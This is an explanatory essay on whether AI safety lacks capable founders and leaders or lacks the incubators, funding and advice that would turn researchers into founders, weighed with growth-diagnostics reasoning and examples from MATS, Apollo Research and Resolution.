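# Does AI safety lack founders and leaders, or the support that turns researchers into founders?

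## The question and the two explanations

AI safety organisations are charities, companies and research groups that try to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which grew out of a training programme for researchers, tests whether models deceive their users. BlueDot teaches courses for people who want to enter the field.

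Many people who fund or staff AI safety work think too few new organisations are starting and existing ones struggle to find good leaders. Some think too few people are able and willing to lead. Others think plenty of strong researchers could lead, but lack the co-founders, early money, advice and back-office help they would need to try. Funders should spend on finding and training leaders if the first explanation is right, and on incubators, small early grants and payroll services for people already in the field if the second is.

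Founding an organisation begins with an idea and, usually, a co-founder. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) advises people to write a one-page pitch, ask for criticism, and then apply to an incubator or to a funder whose open call accepts new organisations. He suggests approaching investors only if the work could plausibly earn revenue. Once funding looks likely, the project needs a legal entity to receive it, either its own or someone else's, and then contracts, payroll and a first few hires. The founders then have to set priorities, supervise staff and raise the next grant. Technical researchers, whose main work is experiments, engineering or theory on the safety of AI systems, may have done none of this before. Generalists, who run projects, people or programmes, may have done much of it but have no research idea to build on.

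Research fellowships are funded programmes, lasting several months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, which Kidd helped to build. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help people start organisations through some mix of co-founder matching, advice, office space and introductions to funders. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that holds money and handles legal and payroll duties for a project with no legal entity of its own. Funders pay for most of this support and employ grantmakers to find, judge and recommend projects. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

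### What each view would lead one to expect

The leadership-shortage view is that too few people could found and run AI safety organisations well, whatever help they were offered. Kidd comes close to this view, naming training programmes and founders as the main constraints on the field's growth. Kidd reports that applications to MATS from would-be mentors grow 1.5-fold a year and those from trainees grow faster, while the number of researchers in the field grows only 1.25-fold a year.

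A critic who replied to Kidd's essay holds a more demanding version. Unlike a normal start-up, a safety charity has no customers who will leave if its product is useless, so its founder needs an independent grasp of which problems matter, and few people have one. The critic expects that if young people are encouraged to become founders without it, many will end up selling training environments to the large AI companies. On this account, extra help for the average applicant could do harm.

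The support-shortage view is that enough capable researchers exist, but too little help is available for them to become founders. It is appealing because many of the steps above can stop a capable person for reasons unrelated to ability, such as not knowing a possible co-founder or not being able to live for six months without a salary. For example, without a workshop that the organisation Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the winter of 2021–22, Kidd would probably have found it hard to make the connections that let MATS grow. Kidd answers the objection that great founders manage without help by pointing out that Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up programme, has produced some great companies. Kidd, the field's best-known advocate for founders, therefore holds parts of both views, and asks funders to raise founders' status and reduce the obstacles they face.

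The two views do part company over what one should see in the field.

| What one can observe | If too few people could lead | If too little help is available |
|---|---|---|
| Incubator places | Places stay empty, or go to weak candidates, even after wide advertising | Places fill, and incubators turn good candidates away |
| Money for new organisations | Funders end the year with money they had meant for new organisations | Good proposals outlast the money, or wait because nobody has time to assess them |
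| Rejected applicants | Applicants just above the line do little better than those just below it, and few in either group succeed | Applicants just above the line do much better, because they got the help |
| Leadership jobs at established organisations | Searches drag on, even where the money and back office are in place | Searches end fairly quickly, because what founders lack is already there |

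None of these observations settles the question alone. Programs may have empty places because they set a high bar or because they are poorly publicized. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, Zurek (2026) notes that many fellowships reject nearly all applicants and still don't fill their places. Either explanation could account for this. Unspent money may mean there are too few founders or too few grantmakers.

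### Binding constraints

Both views may be partly true, in which case the useful question is which shortage to relieve first. The term "binding constraint" comes from a method development economists use for such questions. Here it means the shortage whose easing would raise output most if nothing else changed.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, were writing for governments of poor countries, which receive long lists of recommended reforms and have the political strength to carry out only a few. They treat an economy as a set of activities, each held back by some obstacle, and write the effect of changing one obstacle as:

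du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is the welfare of the average person and τⱼ is the size of obstacle j, such as a tax. λⱼ is the welfare gained by shrinking that obstacle a little, ignoring effects elsewhere. The sum adds those effects, since shrinking one obstacle can widen or narrow the gap between every other activity's value to society (μˢ) and its value to the people who decide on it (μᵖ). Nobody can estimate that sum accurately in advance. The paper's advice is therefore to target the obstacle with the largest λ, where the direct gain is big enough that side effects are unlikely to cancel it. The largest obstacle need not have the largest λ. A heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little damage in a country where nobody wants to invest. Similarly, registering a charity may be the step that founders complain about most without being the reason so few charities exist.

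*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a practitioner's guide to the idea. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) lists the guide's four signs that a constraint binds: its "shadow price" is high, easing it changes results, people try to get around it, and those who least need the scarce resource do best.

A shadow price is what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth, whether or not anyone pays that amount. The 2005 paper shows how the sign works by comparing Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved and invested little. In 1998 Brazil was paying a real overnight interest rate of over 30 per cent and had borrowed abroad almost to the limit, so savings were scarce and investors wanted them. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending their spare cash to firms in neighbouring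 countries, because good projects were scarce at home. When Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, investment hardly moved, so the second sign of a savings shortage was absent too.

An AI safety field with idle funds and few new organisations would look like El Salvador. That would rule out a shortage of early money as the cause, but co-founders, advice and grantmakers' time could still be lacking. The price test is also weaker here than in a market for loans. Donors and boards set charity salaries, so modest pay for directors may mean only that nobody has raised it. The time it takes to find a director is probably a better measure of whether leaders are scarce.

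The two shortages lead to different workarounds. Organisations that lack leaders push researchers into management, and Zurek suspects that some researchers accept out of duty when a director leaves. Founders who lack support use another charity's payroll or live on savings. If one kind of workaround is much more common than the other, that would be evidence of which shortage is greater.

Hausmann illustrates the last sign with an example that Hahn repeats in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. The Sahara has many camels and hardly any hippopotamuses, so one can infer that water limits animal life there. If support is the binding constraint in AI safety, the organisations that thrive should be those whose founders had savings, a reputation and friends among the funders. If leadership is the binding constraint, they should be those that need little leadership, such as small teams of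 researchers who supervise themselves.

Rodrik used the camels to warn that asking successful firms to name their main problem can mislead, because they are the ones that coped. Hahn partly disagrees, since a camel might worry about water too, but separates the constraints on existing firms from those that stop new firms from appearing. This distinction matters for AI safety because most of the testimony comes from people who founded something or who now hire. Researchers who dropped an idea because they couldn't find a co-founder seldom write about it.

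The closest parallel to the two views comes from work on skills. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani distinguish a country with too few skilled people from one where firms cannot reach the skilled people who exist, because of barriers such as licensing rules or customs that keep women out of certain jobs. Employers in both countries report that they cannot find staff. Santos and Hani add that skills are the binding constraint only when they are scarcer than the other things production needs, so studying leaders alone cannot establish a shortage of them.

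The method, borrowed from economics, works less well for AI safety. Economists can compare a country with dozens of others and use market prices as evidence, whereas AI safety is one small field with one dominant funder. Lippolis also reports two objections from within economics. Aghion and Durlauf argue that the method cannot handle a case where supply and demand are both lacking, and Rodriguez asks why one should remove a single constraint fully instead of halving two. Both objections apply here, since good founders and good help for founders could easily be missing together. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that nobody can ever be sure of having found the right constraint. He still finds the method useful because it makes people who recommend a remedy state which shortage they are assuming and what evidence they have for it.

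A wrong diagnosis can also do harm beyond wasting money. Rodrik points out that where a lack of savings is the constraint, reforms that make firms keener to invest mostly raise interest rates. Similarly, if a field has ten organisations and too few managers, an incubator that launches ten more could leave all 20 competing for the same managers.

### How much time to allow

The answer also depends on the time period. Over one year, the number of people ready to run an organisation is roughly fixed, so a funder can support those people but can't add to them. Over five years, that number depends on who got training, a first management job or a chance to found something small and fail at it. A shortage of leaders today may therefore be the result of missing support five years ago. Kidd makes a similar point in complaining that training programmes and incubators "arrived late relative to need".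 Both explanations can therefore be right, but about different years.

The binding constraint also changes over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after fairly small reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues interpret the crisis as a sign that weak institutions, tolerable at first, had become the binding constraint as the economy grew. If incubators succeed in AI safety, the field may be short of heads of operations rather than founders a few years later.

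### The 2026 review

In late April 2026, Zurek gathered all the posts and documents a search could find from roughly the previous three years on hiring needs and training routes in AI safety. Zurek left out those that seemed unreliable, outdated or already covered by others, and summarized the rest by type of role, from technical research to leadership. Five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals and conversations with people in various jobs filled some of the gaps. Ten people commented on the text. Zurek also published the list of sources, announced in *Hiring landscape in AI safety* (2026), so readers can check them.

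Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Every post on the subject relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information, and Zurek knew of no incubator that had published anything about a scarcity of promising founders. Without even basic counts, Zurek estimated that the number of AI safety organisations founded each year is in the low tens, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have real impact. Zurek guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it might equally have enough potential founders and "not nearly enough infrastructure that could support them". Zurek was more inclined to believe there was a shortage of leaders for existing organisations, because senior people are hard to find for almost every role.

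Zurek also describes how one shortage could cause the other. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people in AI safety mostly earn through the research career path. That path filters out people whose talents are not in research. If so, the entrance requirements keep out some potential founders. In Santos and Hani's terms, the skills exist but the field cannot reach them.

Zurek acknowledges having been around AI safety for four months at the time of publication and relying heavily on Kidd and MATS outside the section on grantmaking. Kidd was also one of the ten commenters. Kidd argues that founders are scarce, so this reliance would be more worrying if Zurek had concluded the same. Zurek's undecided verdict is a little more persuasive given those sources. The incubators' silence on whether they can find good founders proves very little, because an incubator that told its donors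 it could not would weaken its case for another grant. Zurek lists the incubators' experience of finding founders among the data that the field most needs to publish.

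## Who is willing to found an AI safety organisation

Zurek found only anecdotes about how many people in AI safety would give up or turn down another job to found an organisation. The fullest argument that too few would is still Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025. Kidd introduces the essay as "a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like" and credits ChatGPT as co-author. He also declares a conflict of interest, because he is co-director of MATS and a field-builder (someone who brings people, money and coordination into AI safety) and stands to gain if readers value field-builders more.

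### The case that the field undervalues founders

Kidd's premise is that a founder contributes more than one additional researcher, because someone who starts a research group or training programme recruits, trains and employs many people. A commenter adds that an employer who loses a candidate can usually hire the next best one, but an organisation may never exist if its potential founder doesn't start it.

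Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would require growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. By his figures, it would grow only about sixfold in that time at the present rate. He has since raised his estimate of the growth in mentor applications to MATS, which he now puts at 2.2-fold a year, and he estimates that fellow applications are growing 1.8-fold a year.

These rates show that more people want to enter the field than it absorbs, but they don't show that it lacks founders. The rate for fellows may also be too high. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned analysis of what appear to be MATS's own records. A companion page, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, lists 1,184 completed applications for the summer 2024 programme and 2,210 for summer 2026. That is about 1.4-fold growth a year, although Kidd's figure may include unfinished applications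 or cover a different period.

MATS has also met some of the demand by growing. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, its *Summer 2025* page 98 and 57, and its *Summer 2026* page 120 and 100. One critic told Kidd that anyone who simply wants a bigger field should join a large existing organisation and help it recruit. Kidd answered that a great founder would add more by starting something new, but gave no evidence.

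Kidd also thinks that temperament discourages people from founding organisations. He thinks people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, and that such people seldom court investors or launch half-finished products. He traces this to the movements that popularised AI safety: effective altruism, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and rationalism, which aims at clearer reasoning. Academics and individual engineers largely founded both, and he thinks their followers still admire original research more than the ability to raise money and run a large team. He offers no data on this. Zurek also guesses that people who devote their careers to reducing risk may dislike taking it, but Zurek had read Kidd, so the guess may not be independent.

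Incentives push the same people further towards research. According to Kidd, researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers than founders do. Many of the founders he considers successful, such as Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, also do research. He complains that the AI safety founders on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours are almost always of this kind. Zurek points out that the field is unusual in this respect, since people in companies, public offices and political parties compete to be in charge for the money and prestige.

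A field-builder who replied to the essay knew several able organisers who had drifted away from the community, partly for this reason. The usual response, they wrote, is that someone truly committed would do the work anyway, but nobody expects that of a researcher who picked a project because it was interesting. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, agreed that status distorts his own choices, and thought MATS has trouble hiring because working there carries less prestige.

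Neel Nanda, a researcher who mentors MATS fellows, disagreed. He thinks founders already have fairly high status, at least once their project seems to have some momentum. Both observations could be true, since founders might lack status in the first months, when giving up is easiest, and gain it only once their project has momentum.

Kidd also complains that grantmakers have slowed the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He writes that an influential memo from 2022 argued against building a mass movement because newcomers would dilute the field's quality. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Kidd accepts that holding back a particular organisation can be right, but thinks that founders now have less reason to expect support for anything ambitious.

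### How much a founder needs to know

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, is the critic who urged people to join large organisations and who worries about founders without an independent grasp of the problems. He agrees that many more people should found organisations, but finds Kidd's arguments weak. He thinks the best organisations came from people who wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems while running them, though he says even this predicts success poorly. He would therefore back people who have shown good judgement in public writing or spent a long time with a mentor with good judgement. He blames a lack of understanding of the problems for what he sees as failures at the Centre for Effective Altruism and in Open Philanthropy's community-building, and he thinks MATS suffers because almost none of its staff do research themselves.

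Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, though not necessarily by publishing research. He added that Open Philanthropy had excellent researchers whose work informed its grants. If he is right about Open Philanthropy, having talented researchers on staff did not guarantee the results Habryka wanted.

Nanda advises gaining experience in the field before founding anything. He argues that a new researcher can defer to a mentor, but a founder has to keep judging what is best, often with no clear sign when a judgement was wrong. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked whether Apollo Research had such a person at the start, Kidd named Chris Akin, its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after the founding. Another commenter objected that Akin seemed to have had no experience in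 AI safety, which was the kind Nanda meant.

Kidd thinks people learn to found organisations the way they learn research, by doing it, and that a healthy field would have many small start-ups, most of which fail. He agrees that strong researchers should lead research start-ups, but disputes that training programmes, advocacy groups and products also need founders with research skills. His best examples of field-builders, including himself, had already gained relevant experience in effective altruism groups or at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they fit Nanda's advice fairly well.

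Another commenter prefers "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing, cannot do it alone and so assemble a team. AI safety organisations have no customers to answer to, so a founder whose main ambition is to build something large will be guided mostly by funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area, and will probably end up doing what those funders, companies and social circles like. The commenter favours people towards the research end of the range and doubts that Kidd's proposals would attract them. This is a serious problem for the proposals, because more podcast interviews and founders' events would appeal most to people who already want to be founders, while a reluctant founder might care more about having someone else handle the accounts.

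### Whether founders should take risks

A commenter named Cleo rejects the idea that AI safety needs bolder founders. Investors in ordinary start-ups like risk because they can lose only the money they put in. Suppose someone invests $1 million in each of ten companies, nine fail, and the tenth returns $30 million. The investor gains $20 million. If each of the nine failures had also done $5 million of damage to the world, the overall result would be a loss of $25 million. Cleo argues that AI safety resembles the second case because an organisation can do as much harm as good. A funder therefore can't rely on backing many risky, unrelated projects. Cleo also cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each decide alone to do something, and the person most likely to go ahead is the one who most overestimates its value.

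Kidd doubts that most AI safety start-ups could do much harm, because the whole economy already puts so much effort into making AI more capable. He makes exceptions for a new company building frontier models and for a toxic advocacy group. He and Habryka disagree about how common harmful start-ups are. Habryka worried about founders selling training environments, and Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, against about 150 organisations promoting safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow within a year or two. They also disagreed about the quality of new organisations. Kidd named seven that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, and Habryka was excited about two of them, quite negative about one and unsure of the rest.

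This exchange mixes two kinds of risk. A founder may lose a salary, a visa or a research career, and the organisation may damage the world. Cleo's argument supports caution about damage to the world, but it doesn't justify making a careful researcher risk a year's income to start something useful. A funder can insure the founder against the personal loss and still refuse projects that look dangerous.

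Multiplying people's efforts also multiplies their mistakes. Jeremy, a commenter, argued that recruits tend to drift from the hard problem to an easier, useless one, and accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd replied that the charge concerned two mentors and that a committee of experts had informed the decision. Jeremy then called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but maintained that founders of new organisations are especially prone to this drift.

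A former recruiter for MIRI, an older AI safety institute, said his clearest effect on anyone at its workshops between 2018 and 2020 was on a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety. The participant decided to work on it, but a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimated that about 2 per cent of MATS alumni work on making models more capable at the leading companies. That is reassuring about MATS, but new founders would have less experience in choosing and advising people.

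### Whether MATS participants got better or worse

The 2022 memo's worry about dilution came up again when Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard in every programme for four years. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the typical participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half of them could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. The dispute is relevant to founders because about a tenth of MATS alumni have founded something.

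Kidd's evidence was the acceptance rate, which fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of applicants who finished every stage. The rate for mentors fell from 100 per cent to 27 per cent for winter 2026. He also said that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, had all risen.

Habryka replied that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate. He argued that a fast-growing field with desirable jobs attracts people who want the jobs and learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, and that raising the standard does not drive them away. Rejected applicants who think they deserve a place may press for lower standards or try to weaken the field's judgement, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd had noticed little such pressure at MATS or in his other work selecting people and projects. Another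 commenter noted that investment banks and consultancies cope with huge numbers of ambitious applicants, although they find out sooner than a safety charity does whether they hired well.

*MATS fellow selection* gives some support to each side. Across the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and mentors rated about 25 to 35 per cent of fellows highly. So in those years the ratings show neither the rise Kidd described nor the fall Habryka described. CodeSignal scores predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings, so rising scores are weak evidence of rising quality.

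The flat ratings are inconclusive because the mentors changed too. Habryka suspected that MATS had recruited more mentors who wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he considered it a strength. He also conceded that the share of "Connectors", his term for people who turn theory into new lines of research, seemed to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally grown with the programme. A new research organisation needs its own direction, so the number of Connectors probably matters more for founding than the average rating. One participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered the fourth as having more very impressive people and also more very incompetent ones.

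*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes including MATS, found that none publishes a comparison group or follows up the applicants it rejects. So nobody can tell whether tighter selection finds better people, or how many potential founders it turns away.

### What the training programmes prepare people for

Training also affects which careers newcomers consider. In spring 2026 the organisers of a new residency for generalists counted more than 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. They counted about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 places, or one for every seven or eight research places.

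The organisers were advertising a programme to fill the gap, so they had a reason to stress it. The count also depends on which programmes it includes, and Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance alone. The organisers estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other staff, so training places are split between research and other work in much the same proportions as existing jobs. That makes the ratio look less odd. But training people in those proportions does little to produce new organisations, because research fellows learn to run a project under a mentor and rarely get to hire anyone, raise money or decide what an organisation should do.

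A researcher who mentors at MATS noticed that even mentors who want their fellows to spend the time thinking know that finishing a project would help the fellows' careers more. If Habryka is right that founders need their own view of which problems matter, fellowships may give capable people too little time to form one.

Fellowships also provide things that people outside research don't get. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, another part of the unsigned analysis, describes a survey of 123 MATS alumni, who mostly credited the programme with giving them contacts and a stronger CV, ahead of new skills. The respondents chose to answer and were probably more successful than average, but their answers fit Zurek's point that founders mostly earn their credibility through research. A later section covers the lack of a career ladder for people whose talents lie outside research.

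The largest programmes have begun to support founders. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announces a track for founders and field-builders, with a stipend of $5,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* page says that the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and that funding is growing faster than the capacity to spend it. Fellows meet regularly with people who have run organisations, and some can stay on for another six to 12 months. One group of mentors comes from Halcyon Futures, which advises and invests in new organisations.

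The track's first cohort finished on 4 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether its projects will last. MATS is offering the track again from January 2027. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* also takes people for work other than research, such as organising an event or planning communications for a new safety organisation. 80,000 Hours, which Kidd had criticised, spoke to him for *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) and now recommends managing research as a career.

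MATS's explanation for the new track fits the view that AI safety lacks leaders, but the track itself offers support: a salary, advice and introductions. Judging by the entry requirements, it might benefit people who have already shown some ability to run things. One mentor asks for a strong record in AI safety operations or impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years of fast promotion at a top consultancy. The track gives these applicants paid time to learn the field and people to vouch for them.

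### Willingness as a shortage or an incentive problem

Low willingness to found organisations supports the view that AI safety lacks leaders only if nothing a funder could reasonably offer would change it. A researcher who would make a good director but stays in research for the pay and prestige is therefore not evidence for that view. Of the causes Kidd lists, funders and institutions can change status, pay and grantmakers' caution. Temperament is harder to change, though a programme can recruit bolder people instead of trying to make cautious people bolder.

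Some evidence suggests that willingness is not very scarce. Kidd says he did little to encourage founders at MATS beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested people to see him. A tenth of alumni founded something, but he claims little credit because he expects most of them already had the idea. He also reports that the incubator Catalyze Impact received a great many applications from researchers. One founder who replied to him thought the obstacle was money, because creating one's own job requires more financial stability than many people have. These reports don't show how good the willing people were, though, and Kidd writes of "the relatively few competent founder-types who are deeply interested in AI safety".

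The critics' objections are strongest on competence. Higher pay and status would lead more people to try, but the understanding that Nanda and Habryka ask for takes years to acquire, and greater rewards would also attract people who mainly want the rewards. That danger is probably greater for founders than for research fellows, since a founder has no mentor to notice a bad choice of problem. It is greatest when newcomers are encouraged, though Kidd says they were not his main audience.

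The case for treating unwillingness as an incentive problem is much stronger for experienced people. A researcher with several years in the field already meets much of the critics' standard, and may be unwilling to found an organisation because they would lose their salary, have to do dull administrative work or fear not getting back into research. Funders can reduce all of these deterrents without lowering the standard for what they fund. A reluctant founder is unlikely to respond to celebrity, but may respond to a year's guaranteed pay and a co-founder who likes running things.

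## How researchers have become founders

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research in 2023 after taking part in MATS. The same year, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he argued that AI safety had many more capable people than its organisations could employ. Other researchers have since started organisations with much more money and help than he could have expected, and they describe different obstacles from his.

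### The argument for more organisations in 2023

When Hobbhahn wrote, he was hiring for Apollo, which had little track record to attract people, yet he thought it had received enough applications to start a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure covers people who could do useful work within a month of starting, and the high figure also includes those who would need up to half a year and a good mentor. He had no formal method and relied on his impressions of the people MATS, Anthropic, DeepMind and others were rejecting. He hoped someone would do the estimate properly.

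Many of those people could only do research alone on a small grant. Hobbhahn thought this suited very few of them, because almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. He also doubted that existing organisations could grow fast enough. He thought they might expand the field tenfold in four years, but he wanted it done in two. A commenter who had asked several organisations why they didn't hire more people concluded that growing is much harder than it looks, because large groups are hard to manage and slow to change direction.

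Hobbhahn proposed a fairly cheap remedy in which two to five people would work together for about six months, repeating and extending other people's experiments until they had ideas of their own. They would then set up an organisation if they worked well together, or look for jobs with the experience they had gained. He suggested that funders advertise a standard package of $250,000 to $500,000 to pay five people for six months.

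Hobbhahn's evidence is mostly about employees, though. Many good applicants would compete for jobs at a few small organisations if founders lacked support, but also if very few people were able to found organisations. Hobbhahn raised the second possibility himself, writing that people with both entrepreneurial skill and the technical talent to steer research "may just be fairly rare". He also suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while possible founders were waiting for signs that funding was available.

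The replies from funders partly confirmed the stand-off. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety research grants, wanted to fund some new organisations but couldn't assess all the plausible proposals. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than to train or do a PhD, because new organisations with young founders had often run into complications. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, guessed that even with twice the donations, the fund would prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations.

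Much of this has changed. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The head of this grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, nearly the opposite of Hobbhahn's complaint. A funder with a fast-growing budget would tend to see things that way, but Hobbhahn, with posts he couldn't afford to create, was biased in the other direction. In April 2025 and April 2026, others wrote the kind of guide for founders that he had asked for.

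### What the founders had done before

Hobbhahn started Apollo soon after entering the field, and Ryan Kidd came to MATS with some experience organising in effective altruism. Two of the most prominent founders of 2026 had much longer research careers.

Geoffrey Irving and six colleagues launched Resolution, a non-profit, in mid-2026. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and combines mathematical theory with experiments that AI systems help to run. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and had earlier led teams building large language models at DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours about hiring Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, to run experiments at OpenAI. He therefore had years of experience hiring and supervising researchers before he launched Resolution.

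His co-founders had varied backgrounds. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Alex Holness-Tofts is closer to a generalist. Holness-Tofts led strategy and operations for a £30 million research fund at the UK institute and had already co-founded two organisations, LASR and Leaf (MATS, *Alex Holness-Tofts*).

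Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, co-wrote a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. He then announced that he was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI, because he thought a company building the technology was the best place to do it (BetaKit, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). On 8 September, Hemmadi (2026) reported that he had instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (*Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

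Kidd credits the incubator Halcyon Futures with helping to launch Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire's chief executive had already founded a company outside AI safety. Someone with that experience knows how to hire staff and approach investors, but may need colleagues to judge which research is worth doing. Tsimerman, by contrast, can judge the research but may need help with hiring and fundraising.

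### Where the co-founders came from

Hobbhahn thinks co-founders are easier to find than people expect. He writes that many researchers would never start an organisation themselves but would quickly join one if somebody else committed to it. Before starting Apollo, he worried that operations (the financial, legal and office work) would hold it back, until he found that many good operations people wanted to enter the field. He blamed earlier hiring difficulties on employers who described the job as everything nobody else wanted to do. Chris Akin joined Apollo as chief operating officer shortly after it started.

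Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK institute and from Timaeus. The two teams had already worked together, which was one of their main reasons for combining. They began looking for an operational leader outside the founding team only after they had raised their money. *Open Thread 445*, a weekly notice on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, included an appeal for a chief operating officer or "operational co-founder" when Resolution was approaching 30 staff.

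The new hire would work with Irving on which staff to hire first and how to divide money among lines of research, then raise about ten times as much money. Suitable candidates might have taken a start-up from its first investment to a late funding round, expanded a research non-profit from 20 to 200 people, or run operations at a leading AI company. Holness-Tofts already had operations experience, so Resolution was presumably looking for someone who had worked at a larger scale, which few people in AI safety can have done. The advertisement is some evidence that experienced leaders are scarce, although many ordinary start-ups also recruit senior managers once they have money.

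Jackson explains in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman founded his institute with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. The pairing fits Neel Nanda's advice that a new organisation needs at least one co-founder with long experience in AI safety.

### Money, offices and legal cover

MATS depended on the connections that Kidd made at Lightcone's workshop. He thinks shared offices such as Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI now give other founders the same kind of access, because grantmakers and influential researchers spend time there. MATS also started with an established name behind it, as SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Hobbhahn doesn't say in his essay who first funded Apollo.

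Resolution got its first funding far more easily. Its founders had set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, with another $52 million to follow if hiring goes well and the research needs the computing power. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It was Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant and Resolution's only funding at the start. Coefficient Giving approved the first $10 million for Tsimerman's institute even faster, 12 days after the first conversation.

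Smaller projects have also raised money this year. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes Sampura Research, a non-profit that former Google researcher Rishub Jain co-founded. He and his co-founder had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, to build a system in which people and AI together judge other models. Jain had first asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover research costs, and the grantmaker Jake Mendel said the funder had encouraged Jain to return with a more ambitious plan.

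These researchers got money quickly, and they had reputations or worked at well-known companies. The support-shortage view predicts this, but the same thing would happen if funders were simply picking the most able people. Tsimerman's case helps a little to distinguish the two explanations, because a Fields Medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability but almost no evidence of the ability to run an institute. His reputation probably got him a hearing that a better manager without a prize would not have had.

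Hobbhahn recommended that small groups use fiscal sponsors for legal cover, and named Rethink Priorities, Effective Ventures and Charity Entrepreneurship. Resolution merged with Timaeus, an existing organisation. The job board Simplify lists Timaeus as Timaeus Research Inc., so the merger may have provided a legal entity and payroll as well as researchers. Resolution also found an office in its first couple of months. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* notes that Tsimerman's institute has no parent institution. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027.

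Even a well-funded organization can run into administrative problems. Resolution launched as Sequent, but its founders changed the name two weeks later because a friend had launched a start-up called Sequent about a month before them, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

### What the founders found hardest

None of these founders names registration or payroll as the main difficulty. Kidd stresses contacts, and Hobbhahn stresses the money and mentors needed to take on the people he was rejecting. Resolution's founders write that a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the money now available, and admit that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting such people themselves. They don't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, which could leave fewer openings for people early in their careers.

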